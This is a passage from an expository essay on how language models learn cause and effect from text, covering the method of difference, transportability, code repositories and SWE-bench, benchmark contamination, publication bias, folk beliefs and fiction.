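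Tiehen concludes that language models will probably pass the test one day, and that this will show a weakness in the test. He says such a system has "no pretensions to originate anything", Ada Lovelace's phrase about Charles Babbage's planned computer. The system depends on humans who can act and imagine, and who then describe what they found in text it can access.

A system that can only read depends on other people to intervene and report the results, much as an astronomer who has never built a telescope depends on other people's observations. This dependence matters most where nobody has acted yet. If no one has ever set X in a situation like the present one, there may be no report that distinguishes world A from world B, and the system has no way of getting one. Where people have acted, the objection that the system depends on them is more about who deserves credit for the knowledge than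 about whether the system has it.

Tiehen raises a deeper worry in the later paper, where he takes Pearl's limit as a premise and works out what it implies for language models' grasp of other minds. He observes that one could teach a machine the word "pain" by describing what causes pain and what pain causes, but could not teach it the word "causes" this way, because the lesson would already use the word. Similarly, a reader of "X works" learns something about acting only if they already connect "works" with what happens when someone does X.

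Text may supply part of the connection between the word "works" and the outcomes of actions. After "X works", a corpus often describes people doing X and getting Y, and after "X doesn't work", people doing X without getting Y. A model that predicts these passages well has linked the word to outcomes, at least as text describes them. This link may fall short of understanding, but it is what matters for most practical purposes.

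### Learning which words make a difference

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives a rival account of how language models learn causal structure, one that doesn't use Pearl's framework. He argues that the models don't use Pearl's rules for calculating effects, so those rules can't explain how they learn it. He thinks they use a version of the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill made famous. The method compares two cases that differ in only one relevant circumstance. If the outcome also differs, that circumstance made the difference. People use this method when they flip one switch at a time in an unfamiliar room to find out which light each switch controls.

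For a language model, the circumstances are the words so far and the outcome is the next word. Pietsch gives the example of a sentence stating that the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund". Replacing "German" with "French" changes the last word to "chien", but replacing "word" with "token" leaves it the same. A model that missed either fact would predict some sentences badly, and training would correct it. Pietsch argues that with enough variety in the text, this process separates the words that matter from those that merely tend to be present. He notes that developers collect text from as many fields as possible and delete repeated sentences, which makes sense if models learn more from variety than from repetition.

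This explains how training could find structure in text, but it explains less well why that structure should hold outside the text. The method of difference works only if nothing else relevant changes between the two cases, which Pietsch calls the homogeneity condition. World B breaks this condition because the hidden coin changes whenever X does. In Pietsch's example, rain makes a street wet, and raincoats go with wet streets 95 percent of the time. He argues that a model will learn to ignore the raincoats because relying on them causes errors. That is correct if the text mentions the rain, but if it mentions only the raincoats, the model that predicts best will rely on them.

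Pietsch adds the proviso that the structure in text matches the world if the training corpora are "adequately chosen". An adequate corpus would have to mention the confounders or include cases in which somebody changed one thing at a time. His account therefore needs much the same assumption about writers as the two-world example does. It contributes a plausible explanation of how a model gets from sentences to general rules.

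### When a report can stand in for an intervention

Suppose that people in one place, S, did x, and that some of them wrote down whether y followed. A model trained on what they wrote now has to say what would happen if someone did x in another place, T. Let Q(y | x) be the probability the model gives to y when told that someone is going to do x. The model's answer is right if each step in this chain holds:

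P<sub>T</sub>(y | do(x)) = P<sub>S</sub>(y | do(x)) = P<sub>S</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>S</sub>(y | x, written down) ≈ Q(y | x)

From left to right, the steps require that the effect transports from S to T, that nothing confounded the action in S, that people reported faithfully, and that training extracted what they reported.

Confounding occurs when whatever made people act also affected the outcome, as drought did in Murcia. The outcome then doesn't show the effect of the action alone. Without random assignment, a reader can sometimes adjust for the confounder, provided the text records it.

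Unfaithful reporting can mislead as much as confounding, even if nobody lies. If many people in world B set X to 1 by hand, half of them will see Y = 1. If those who succeed are four times as likely to write about it, 80 percent of the reports will describe a success, and the record will look exactly as it would in world A with every case reported. Every action was a real intervention and every report is accurate, but a reader who estimates the success rate from the reports will expect 80 percent when the true rate is 50 percent.

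A result from one place fails to transport to another when the two places differ in something that changes the effect. A planting date that works in Kenya may ruin a crop in Norway. The original report can be entirely accurate and still mislead, and the writer may have had no reason to mention the climate because all the local readers knew it.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text. If a word follows a given context in a share p of cases, and the model gives it probability q, the average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p. Pietsch derives this result to show that a well-trained model reproduces the relative frequencies in its corpus. These are frequencies of sentences, so if a rumour appears in a thousand places and a trial that refutes it in three, training rewards the model for giving the rumour a high probability in the contexts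 where people repeat it. To give the trial its proper weight, the model must also learn from other text that trials and rumours predict different things about what happens next.

Putting sound evidence into the training data evidently does not guarantee that a model will draw the right conclusion from it. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested whether a larger share of interventional data in pretraining makes a model better at judging whether an effect is positive or negative. It used artificial worlds in which X increased Y although the two were negatively correlated. The models' corrected accuracy did not improve steadily as the interventional share rose from zero to 100%. At the six shares tested, it was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4.

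The four conditions are sufficient for a correct answer, but reports can be useful without meeting all of them. Two errors may cancel, and a reader who knows roughly how biased a source is can correct for the bias. Someone who only wants to know whether X helps at all needs only reports that are somewhat more common in worlds where it does. In the two-world example, writers in world B wrongly praised X 30 percent of the time, but the reports still moved the odds in the right direction.

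### Effects that nobody has reported

No corpus can report every action in every setting, but some of the missing effects can be calculated from the reported ones. Bareinboim and colleagues call the general problem data fusion, which means combining datasets that come from different places, by different methods and with different biases. Two questions are more specific: whether a particular collection of experiments and observations determines a further effect (general identifiability), and whether a result from one population determines the result in another (transportability).

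Here is an invented case. A trial finds that a reminder letter raises the share of patients who take a tablet from 20 to 60 percent. Another trial, in the same population, finds that the tablet raises the recovery rate from 30 to 50 percent. Nobody has tested what the letter does to recovery. If the letter affects recovery only by getting people to take the tablet, and if taking the tablet and recovering have no hidden common cause, then with z for whether a patient takes the tablet:

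P(recovery | do(letter)) = Σ P(recovery | do(z)) P(z | do(letter))

With the letter, the recovery rate is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30, or 42 percent. Without it, the rate is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30, or 34 percent. The letter therefore raises the recovery rate by 8 percentage points. The formula can give the wrong answer if careful people are both more likely to take their tablets and more likely to recover for other reasons.

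Carrying a result to a new population can be just as simple. Suppose a treatment cures 40 percent of older patients and 80 percent of younger ones, and half the patients in the trial were old. The trial's overall cure rate will be 60 percent. In a town where 80 percent of patients are old, the treatment should cure 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 80, or 48 percent. This calculation requires separate figures for each age group in the trial report, and age must be the only relevant difference between the two populations. It also requires knowing what share of the town's patients are old. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that causal assumptions without correct observational frequencies also leave effects undetermined.

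The effects of other combinations generally can't be worked out from trials of each action alone. Two drugs may each be safe in trials where nobody took the other, but deadly together. One exception is when the first action affects the outcome only by changing a certain quantity, and the second fixes that quantity directly. The first action then makes no difference, so a trial of the second alone shows the effect of doing both.

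An analyst needs a diagram to tell these cases apart, showing which variables affect which and where there may be hidden common causes. Pearl's do-calculus provides three rules for rewriting one probability as another. Bareinboim and colleagues report that the rules are complete, meaning that if the available experiments and observations determine an effect, given the diagram, some sequence of the rules leads to a formula for it. In a corpus, the diagram also has to come from the text, but the calculations depend mostly on the absence of connections, which writers rarely mention.

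### What perfect experiments leave open

Even a complete and truthful record of every possible experiment would not answer every counterfactual question. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a treatment that makes no difference to the survival rate, which is 50% with or without it. In one possible world, half the patients would live with or without treatment, and the other half would die either way. In another, half would live only if treated, and the other half only if untreated. Every trial would come out the same in both worlds. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first world, and would have lived without it in the second.

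Experiments do narrow the possibilities. In world A, Y is 1 in 80 percent of cases when someone sets X to 1, and in 20 percent when they set it to 0. Therefore, in between 60 and 80 percent of cases, Y would match X whether X were set to 1 or 0. For a case in which both X and Y were 1, the chance that Y would have been 0 if X had been 0 lies between 75 and 100 percent. If Y always matched X in experiments, this range would shrink to a single value, 100 percent. This is one reason people can be much more confident about individual cases when they repair taps and programs than they can be about individual patients.

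Text can sometimes contain evidence that a table of experimental results lacks, because the writer may have seen how an outcome came about. A coroner who finds that a drug stopped a patient's heart has evidence about that patient that survival rates don't contain. The firing squad puzzle is an extreme case, because the story states the rules directly, such as that either shot kills. A list of executions would convey those rules poorly, even if someone had ordered the riflemen at random to fire or hold back. The rules amount to a structural causal model, from which a reader who accepts them can work out the answer.

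## Code repositories, bug trackers and debugging threads

A computer program, like the story of the firing squad, is a set of stated rules. Anyone with a copy can change one rule, run the program again and see what is different. Programmers also keep unusually thorough records of doing this. They store each project in a repository, usually using Git, which keeps every saved version. Each saved change, called a commit, carries a short message about its purpose. Users report faults as issues in a bug tracker. A developer who wants to change the code opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can discuss and test before merging it into the project. An issue and its pull request often contain the action, the reason, the comparison and the outcome together, which few other kinds of writing do.

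### A bug in Django's usernames

Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites in Python, once checked new usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The brackets list the permitted characters, and the dollar sign marks the end of the name. But in Python the dollar sign also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted "alice" followed by a line break. The bug report proposed replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the report and its fix.

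To reproduce the fault, a developer enters "alice" plus a line break into the username check, which accepts it. The developer then writes a test, a short program that fails as long as the check accepts this name. Suppose the developer then makes two unsuccessful attempts at a fix. The first switches on Python's multi-line matching, but the test still fails because the dollar sign now matches before every line break. The second allows only lowercase letters, followed by `\Z`. The new test passes, but an older test fails because the check now rejects "alice.smith". The real patch only changed the dollar sign in the pattern to `\Z`.

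| Version of the rule | "alice" plus a line break | "alice.smith" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Accepted (wrong) | Accepted |
| Multi-line matching (invented) | Accepted (wrong) | Accepted |
| Lowercase letters only (invented) | Rejected | Rejected (wrong) |
| The real patch | Rejected | Accepted |

The bug is one of 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI models repair real software. The model receives the issue's text and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It solves the problem if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed.

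### Running both versions

A patch changes a program the way an intervention changes a structural causal model, by replacing one rule and leaving the others alone. A developer can run both versions on the same input and compare the results, whereas a doctor never sees both outcomes for one patient. The developer's reason for making the patch doesn't confound the comparison, because the old version can still be run.

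The counterfactual is not quite exact, because a program's behaviour can depend on the clock, the network, random numbers or the software around it. OpenAI notes that some SWE-bench tests could fail just because of the operating system or the version of Python. Developers reduce such differences by packaging a program with everything it needs to run.

Old versions also help developers find the change that caused a fault. Suppose a test passed in January and fails in June, with 1,000 commits in between. The command `git bisect` picks the version in the middle and runs the test there. The result shows which half of the history contains the change that broke the test. Each run halves the number of candidates, so about ten runs leave a passing version and a failing version that differ by a single commit. This is Mill's method of difference, with almost everything else held constant. It works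 if the fault stayed in place once it had appeared. Even then, the commit may only have exposed an older mistake.

Bisection also needs every version to run, and splitting a change carelessly across commits can prevent that. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, give the example of a program that looks up its default storage system by name in a list. One edit replaces "local" with "sqlite" in the list, and another changes the default from "local" to "sqlite". With either edit alone, the program crashes as it loads, so the two make sense only as a single intervention. The Linux kernel's guidelines require the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series, partly so that bisection will work.

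Jiang and colleagues tested whether this kind of history helps AI agents. They collected 453 large agent-written patches that had broken a previously passing test. Their method split each patch into smaller commits that all ran, then used bisection to identify a suspect commit. With this information, one repair agent's success rate rose from 26.9 to 31.3 percent and another's from 30.8 to 36.0 percent. The average relative gain was 16.6 percent, compared with 4.5 and 6.1 percent for two other ways of splitting the patches. Only the new method's histories came with a bisection result, so the experiment doesn't show how much the splitting contributed by itself. In one case, a misleading commit message made an agent repeatedly doubt a correct repair.

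### What model developers collect

A very large code corpus can still contain no record of changes. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) drew on code in 619 programming languages from the Software Heritage archive, and added pull requests, notebooks and documentation. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the training part of The Stack v2's successor, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, has about 4.9 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 550 billion for the second version. But that part holds only a single snapshot of each repository's main branch, as GitHub stood in August 2025. The snapshot of Django contains the corrected username rule but no sign that the rule was ever different. Notebooks are documents in which people run pieces of code and see the results underneath, and the training part keeps the code but removes the results.

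Other collections keep the changes, such as CommitPack (2023), which pairs the contents of a file before and after each commit. Such data are repetitive. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) found that a typical history in a random sample of 306 repositories holds the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. In 25 mature projects the figure was 89. About 90% of the tokens in a changed file were there before the change, so training on whole files mostly teaches a model to copy. StarCoder, an earlier code model, avoided much of this by usually training on a few lines around each edit.

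Developers normally remove repetition with software that groups near-identical files and keeps one from each group. When Chopra ran such software across the versions of each file, about two copies' worth of text remained. This suits a developer who wants finished code, but it would often delete the version before or after an edit, so the two could no longer be compared. Chopra therefore advises against removing near-identical versions when the aim is to teach a model about edits.

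Pull requests add reasons and discussion. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's collection, in which the model is given a project's files and must reconstruct the submitted changes. The collection includes descriptions, linked issues and reviewers' comments where they exist. *GitHub Issues & Kaggle Notebooks* contains issue threads and notebooks from a data-science competition site. *PR4Code* (2026) is far smaller, with 13,339 pull requests, but keeps the 46,334 separate commits inside them. Nearly all these collections come from public projects. An exception is *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026), a set of 4,687 company repositories with their full histories, assembled under a restricted licence.

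Developers can also create records by running code. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, presents the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model. The team ran Python functions and recorded the values of their local variables line by line. It also had AI agents repair programs and recorded each command with the computer's response. For some of these tasks, the team deliberately broke working code, for example by swapping two variables or removing a return statement, and checked that the tests then failed. These changes are interventions in Pearl's strict sense because the program's earlier behaviour did not prompt them.

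The table gives the size of one collection of each kind.

| Kind of record | Size | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots (The Stack v3, training version) | 173 million repositories | Absent | Absent |
| Commits (CommitPack) | 57.7 million | Code before and after, with a message | Seldom |
| Merged pull requests (NVIDIA) | 12.1 million | The patch | Acceptance, sometimes with a discussion |
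| Issue threads (GitHub) | 15.5 million | In users' words | In users' words |
| Notebooks (Kaggle) | 580,195 | Code | Printed results, if kept |
| Execution traces (Meta) | 120 million functions | Each line as it runs | The variables afterwards |
| Agent sessions (Meta) | 3 million | Each command | The computer's response |

People on question-and-answer forums such as Stack Exchange also describe what they tried before asking for help, so these forums are one of the few places where records of failed attempts regularly survive.

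### What models learn from code

Early experiments tested whether training on code improves reasoning about other subjects. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code with two models trained on text alone, one of which had 13 billion parameters. The model trained on code did better than both on most reasoning tasks. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from many existing models and estimated that natural-language reasoning is best when code makes up 15 to 25 percent of the pretraining data, so adding more code does not always help.

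*Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical Inference Performance?* (2024) tested which features of code help with logical inference by training models on altered Python programs and then giving them logic problems. Removing the comments did fairly little harm on one of the tests. Shuffling the variable names ruined performance on all of them. The shuffled programs were still grammatical Python, but a value computed on one line no longer reached the line that used it. The models had evidently learned something from how one step depends on another, as well as from the surface form of code.

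Training on code can have only a slight benefit outside programming. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared four treatments of 14 base models: no further training, or further training on code, ordinary language, or both. One of the two treatments with code performed best on 86 percent of mathematics and code-reading tasks, but on only 64 percent of language tasks. Chance alone would produce about 50 percent, since two of the four treatments included code.

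None of these studies separates finished code from records of changes and runs, but Meta's team did so with models of 8 billion parameters. It trained one model on 6 trillion tokens, then made four versions by continuing the training for 1 trillion more, with different data for each. All four received the same training on example tasks before the repair test. In the output test, a model must predict what a short function will return for a given input.

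| Added to the last trillion tokens | Correct outputs (%) | SWE-bench Verified problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4 | 14.6 |
| Pull requests | 44.6 | 18.6 |
| Pull requests and execution traces | 73.9 | 18.4 |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5 | 22.1 |

Training on traces greatly improved the models' predictions of what code does but did not help them repair it, while pull requests helped with repair but not with prediction. So a model can learn the consequences of each step in a program without getting better at choosing a change. This supports the worry that a model may not use what it knows about causes when it has to act. However, the prediction test used short functions, while the repairs involved whole projects, so the models may have learned about cause and effect at too small a scale to help with repairs.

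When tracing held-out functions, the full-sized Code World Model predicted more than 96 percent of the intermediate states exactly. It gave the correct output more often when it reasoned in ordinary language (94.3 percent) than when it wrote out a full trace (87.7 percent).

Singhal and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a stronger model with 30 billion parameters. They trained one version on 100 billion tokens of their full mixture and another on 100 billion tokens of the same mixture without agent sessions, which left pull requests, repositories, commits and logs. They then trained both versions, and a baseline without this earlier training, on the same example tasks. The baseline solved 59.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems, the version without agent sessions 60.5 percent, and the version with the full mixture 63.5 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the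 researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be noise, so the gain from the human records alone is too small to count as an improvement.

Agent sessions made up only about a tenth of the mixture but produced most of the gain. This may be because they include the computer's response to each action, which pull requests lack. The test also required the model to work as an agent, so the gain could also have come from learning that format, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

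Human records clearly taught a model to track edits to a file. In the LoCoDiff test, a model must work out what a file contains after a long series of edits. When commit histories and multi-file edits made up half of a 10-billion-token training run, the model reproduced 29.8 percent of the files exactly, compared with 1.3 percent without such data. This is a direct form of learning from recorded actions, but tracking how edits change a file is much easier than working out what the edited program will do.

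Singhal and colleagues found that a model solved fewer problems when it was trained to predict the computer's responses, which show what each command did, as well as the agent's commands. The model trained to predict both solved 27.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems, while one that read the responses but was trained to predict only the commands solved 37.8 percent. This counts against the idea that better prediction of outcomes automatically produces better choices. They suggest that long file listings and error logs use up the model's capacity. Meta's team trained its model to predict about half of the responses, but did not report how it would have performed without that training.

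### What repositories leave out

Most developers tidy up their work before they publish it. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that well-maintained projects most often use "squash and merge", which combines all the commits in a pull request into one. The main history then shows the finished change without the failed attempts that led to it. Many other failed attempts never reach the repository because the developer deletes them.

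The makers of training data discard more. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a collection that keeps merged pull requests and drops abandoned or replaced ones. This is a sensible way to find good code, but it removes many proposed changes that didn't work out. A model trained only on merged patches can learn what a successful repair looks like, but is less able to learn how often a plausible repair fails. Meta's team kept both successful and failed agent sessions because it wanted the model to learn how the computer responds to mistakes too.

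Even a complete history of a patch seldom includes what happened when the program ran. Singhal and colleagues added build and automated test logs to make up for this, but their model trained on more than 30 tokens of pull requests for every token of logs. Rerunning old code can recover some of the missing outcomes. Meta's team tried up to 40 earlier versions of a project and kept traces from at most four. Some old versions would not run because the surrounding software had changed.

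Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. On many question-and-answer forums, the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted, which shows that they were satisfied but not that the answer fixed the fault. They may have changed something else at the same time, or the answer may have only hidden the symptom. Tests are stricter, but they can also be wrong. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. The share among all 500 problems is probably lower, because the audit covered only problems that were hard for o3.

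Finally, one change may combine several fixes. A pull request for SymPy, a mathematics program, fixed three faults in the same function. The benchmark's description mentioned only one, but its tests checked all three, and models often failed because they fixed only the fault described. Anyone who learns from such a patch has to work out which lines fixed which fault. AI agents may be making this harder, because their patches on SWE-bench Verified are about twice the size of human ones, according to a figure Jiang and colleagues cite.

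### Fixes the models had already read

SWE-bench problems come from popular public projects, so a model may have read the solution during training. OpenAI checked for this in 2026 by having GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each model reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem's text, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identification number of the Django username bug, wrote out the bug report and the correct patch, including the line numbers.

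GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI also found signs that memorization had raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced it around version 4.1. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorization had added overall, but it stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

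Keeping benchmark answers out of training data is difficult because a fix remains in later versions of a file. Chopra found the lines of a typical SWE-bench fix in 18 later versions of the files it had changed, not counting exact copies of the repaired file. Deleting the original commit would not remove these versions. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which trained models on pull requests, excluded every repository that SWE-bench Verified draws on, and Meta's team did the same for its agent sessions.

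A recalled fix is a true record of an intervention and is useful to someone with exactly that bug, but it does not show that the model could repair a new one. Comparisons between versions of the same model are more reliable than raw scores, since both versions start with the same memorized material. Problems with no public solution are more reliable still, such as those in DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks written from scratch for the test. Singhal and colleagues' full mixture raised the DeepSWE score of a larger, 120-billion-parameter model from 11.7 to 15.7 percent. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over to new work, although this mixture again included agent sessions.

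### Beyond software

Some records of physical work are close to those of programmers because the work can be repeated with a change or reversed. A cook can repeat a recipe with less salt, and a mechanic can put the old part back to see whether the noise returns. But nobody can return a patient, a harvest or an election to its earlier state. Code also meets most of the conditions for trusting a report unusually well. For example, a patch that works on one computer will usually work on another with the same software.

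A model trained heavily on code could learn to credit the latest change with any improvement that follows. That is usually right in a repository, but flu usually clears up without treatment, and the same habit would lead the model to credit ginger broth with curing it. None of the ablations tested for this. They measured performance on logic problems, output prediction and program repair, in which nothing gets better by itself.

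Software companies face the same difficulty whenever an outcome depends on people. A company can rerun an old version of its checkout page to see how the page behaves, but this doesn't show what last week's customers would have bought if they had seen that version. To learn whether a new page increases sales, the company has to run a randomised trial on its visitors.

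## Publication bias, folk beliefs and fiction

Suppose a web shop runs randomised trials of twenty new checkout pages, and one of them seems to raise sales. The company's blog will probably describe that page and leave out the other nineteen. The post may be accurate in every detail, but someone who reads hundreds of posts like it will expect far too much of new checkout pages. The Murcia record was distorted because drought determined when people acted, whereas this distortion arises because people choose which actions to write about based on their outcomes.

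Selective reporting works like a filter between what happened and what people wrote. Let P(y) be the true share of cases with outcome y, and r(y) the chance that someone reports a case with that outcome. Then:

P(y | written down) = P(y) r(y) / Σ P(y′) r(y′)

An outcome's share of the text is its true share times r, the chance that someone reports it, divided by the sum of these products over all possible outcomes. If r is the same for every outcome, it cancels out, and the shares in the text are correct even if only one case in a million is reported. The shares are distorted when people are more likely to report some outcomes than others.

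### A hundred trials of a useless treatment

Suppose researchers run 100 trials of a treatment that does nothing. They use a one-sided 5 percent test, so they declare the treatment effective if chance alone would produce such a good result only 5 percent of the time. About five trials will pass by luck. The other 95 give null results, meaning the researchers can't distinguish the effect from zero. Journals publish all five lucky trials and a tenth of the null results.

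| Result | Trials run | Chance of publication | Expected publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the treatment | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Null | 95 | 10% | 9.5 |

About a third of the published trials (5 of 14.5) favour a treatment that does nothing.

Now suppose that another treatment does work, and that 80 of 100 trials detect its effect. The same journals publish those 80 and two of the 20 null results, so 98 percent of the published trials favour it. The published results still distinguish the two treatments. A reader who knew that journals were ten times as likely to publish a success could recover the useless treatment's true success rate by dividing its five published successes by ten, which gives 0.5 successes to 9.5 null results, or 5 percent. But if journals published no null results, every published trial of either treatment would favour it, and only the number of papers would differ.

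The filter also exaggerates effects. A trial's standard error is the typical size of the chance error in its result. A trial of the useless treatment passes the test only if it overstates the effect by at least 1.64 standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the trials that pass overstate it by 2.06 standard errors on average. Averaging these with the published null results gives an apparent effect of 0.64 standard errors. Without the filter, the average of 14 or 15 trials of equal size would rarely be off by more than about half a standard error, so anyone who pooled the published trials would probably conclude that the treatment works.

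### How strong the filter is in research

To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results. Researchers can therefore compare the trials that took place with those published in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) makes this comparison for 74 trials of 12 drugs. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that suggested a positive outcome, and three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment.

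If missing trials had been the only distortion, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73 percent, would have looked positive. Favourable presentation raised this to 48, or 94 percent. Among all the trials, published or not, the true figure was 51 percent. Overall, the drugs' effect looked 32 percent larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

Publication bias can weaken over time. The follow-up study *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 trials of four newer drugs, approved after journals and lawmakers had begun to require companies to register trials and report results. Journals presented 47 percent of the negative trials accurately, up from 11 percent for the older drugs, and exaggerated the average effect half as much. But the improvement was uneven. For vilazodone, journals published both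 positive trials and none of the five negative ones.

Most fields have no regulator with a complete list of studies, so researchers have to estimate what is missing. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used a language model to classify the abstracts of political science articles published since 2010. Of the 39,820 articles with statistical tests, 94 percent reported at least one significant result in the abstract and 1.7 percent reported only null results. To estimate how many null results to expect, they assumed that three quarters of political scientists' hypotheses are true and that a typical test detects a true effect only a quarter of the time. Under these assumptions, 80 percent of tests should give a null result, and a third of studies with five independent tests should have only null results. The published record fits these assumptions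 only if a study with only null results has less than a 4 percent chance of leading to a published abstract that mentions a null result.

That estimate combines the effects of researchers dropping projects, authors emphasising their successes and editors rejecting failures. It also covers only abstracts. If a model is trained on full articles, its training data will include some null results that the abstracts leave out.

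Publication rules seem to strongly affect how many published results are positive. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Positive results appeared in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

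*Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) compares four fields. It uses more than 68,000 meta-analyses, each of which pools the results of many studies of the same question, and estimates how their conclusions would change after a correction for publication bias. For the median meta-analysis, the middle columns show the probability that an effect exists, starting from even odds. The last column shows how many times larger the average effect was before the correction.

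| Field | Before correction (%) | After correction (%) | Exaggeration of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.0 | 29.7 | 1.62 times |
| Environmental sciences | 99.8 | 70.7 | 1.78 times |
| Psychology | 98.9 | 55.7 | 1.39 times |
| Economics | 99.9 | 29.7 | 2.16 times |

The correction relies on patterns such as small studies reporting larger effects, which can have other explanations. Even so, the figures suggest that to predict true effects, a model would have to cut the average published effect by more than half in economics but by only about 28 percent in psychology, so applying the same discount to every field would not be enough.

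### Stronger words than the evidence supports

Writers can also describe a correlation as a cause. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* examines 60 abstracts that *The BMJ*, a medical journal, published in 2018. Twelve were inconsistent about causation, and in nine of these, the aim was to study an association but the conclusion was causal. Press releases also contain exaggerated causal claims. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* cites a study that found them in 33 percent of 462 releases.

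These exaggerations can be avoided. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases that overstated correlational evidence fell from 28 to 13 percent after a widely shared paper on the subject. The researchers note that this evidence is itself correlational, so the earlier paper may not have caused the fall. *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial of more careful wording, found no detectable loss of press coverage. Journalists picked up 55 percent of the press releases in both groups.

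Subtler wording is harder to correct for. *Watch your language* counts causal words in 200 observational studies in veterinary science. In the main text, 187 studies used the cautious words "association" or "associated", but 110 also used "increases" or "decreases", which a reader could take as the effect of an action. A model that learned what "increases" means from laboratory reports would misread some of these studies.

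### Remedies and omens

Many folk beliefs about causes come from the *post hoc* fallacy, the assumption that if one thing followed another, it happened because of it. The fallacy is especially tempting with illness, because people tend to take a remedy when they feel worst, and are then likely to improve anyway. Timing can also suggest harm. *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, an online essay, notes that children receive many vaccines at about the age when autism becomes apparent, which helps explain why some parents connect the two.

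The essay also suggests that such intuitions fail so often because people learn about causes from simple situations, such as catching a ball, in which few things affect each other. In medicine or economics, a large web of causes connects almost everything, and two things are far more likely to share a distant cause than to affect each other directly. Experts make the same mistake. The essay describes a study that compared statistical estimates for two American job programmes with the results of randomised experiments. For one programme, none of 12 estimates came reasonably close to the experimental result, and for the other, only four of 12 did.

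Selective reporting then strengthens the belief. Suppose one in a thousand dreams about an old friend happens to come before a call from that friend. People write down half of these coincidences, but only one in 10,000 of the dreams that aren't followed by a call. By the formula, 83 percent of the written dreams will seem to have come true.

In everyday writing, people report what seems worth mentioning, which is not always success. Almost nobody writes that they turned on a tap and water came out. On a car repair forum, most posts about a car model describe breakdowns, because owners whose cars start every morning have no reason to post. Readers can correct for journals' bias towards positive results by lowering their estimate of how often something works, but doing the same with a repair forum would make the error worse.

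### Causes in fiction

Fiction authors invent the outcomes of actions rather than selecting from real events, and they often choose the outcome the story needs. A character who coughs in the first chapter of a nineteenth-century novel may well die by the end. A plan that the heroes explain in full beforehand usually goes wrong, because its success would repeat what readers already know. A guard hit on the head stays unconscious for as long as the plot requires and wakes with a headache, whereas a real blow that knocks someone out for several minutes can cause lasting brain damage.

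Novels also contain a lot of reliable incidental knowledge. In novels, dropped glasses break and wet wood smokes, because readers would notice if they did not. A story is therefore a better guide to causes that the plot does not depend on than to those it does.

Several cues could help a model tell these kinds of writing apart. A trial report gives the number of patients, a margin of error and often a registration number. A folk remedy is more likely to be credited to a relative, such as a grandmother. A novel describes its characters' private thoughts, not all of which a factual writer could know. Pretraining encourages a model to use such cues because they help it predict the next word. For instance, a talking frog is much more likely in a fairy tale than in a zoology paper.

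Cues to a text's genre can fail. Advertisers imitate trial reports, and people quote films without saying so. Developers often cut long books into pieces for training, so a model may receive the middle of a novel without its title page. Even if a model can recognise a genre, separate experiments are needed to test how much it relies on that genre's claims.

### Treatments that do nothing

Psychologists test for false causal beliefs by showing people a series of patients, some of whom took a pill and some of whom recovered. If the recovery rate is 40 percent both with and without the pill, the records are no evidence that the pill works, but people often say it does.

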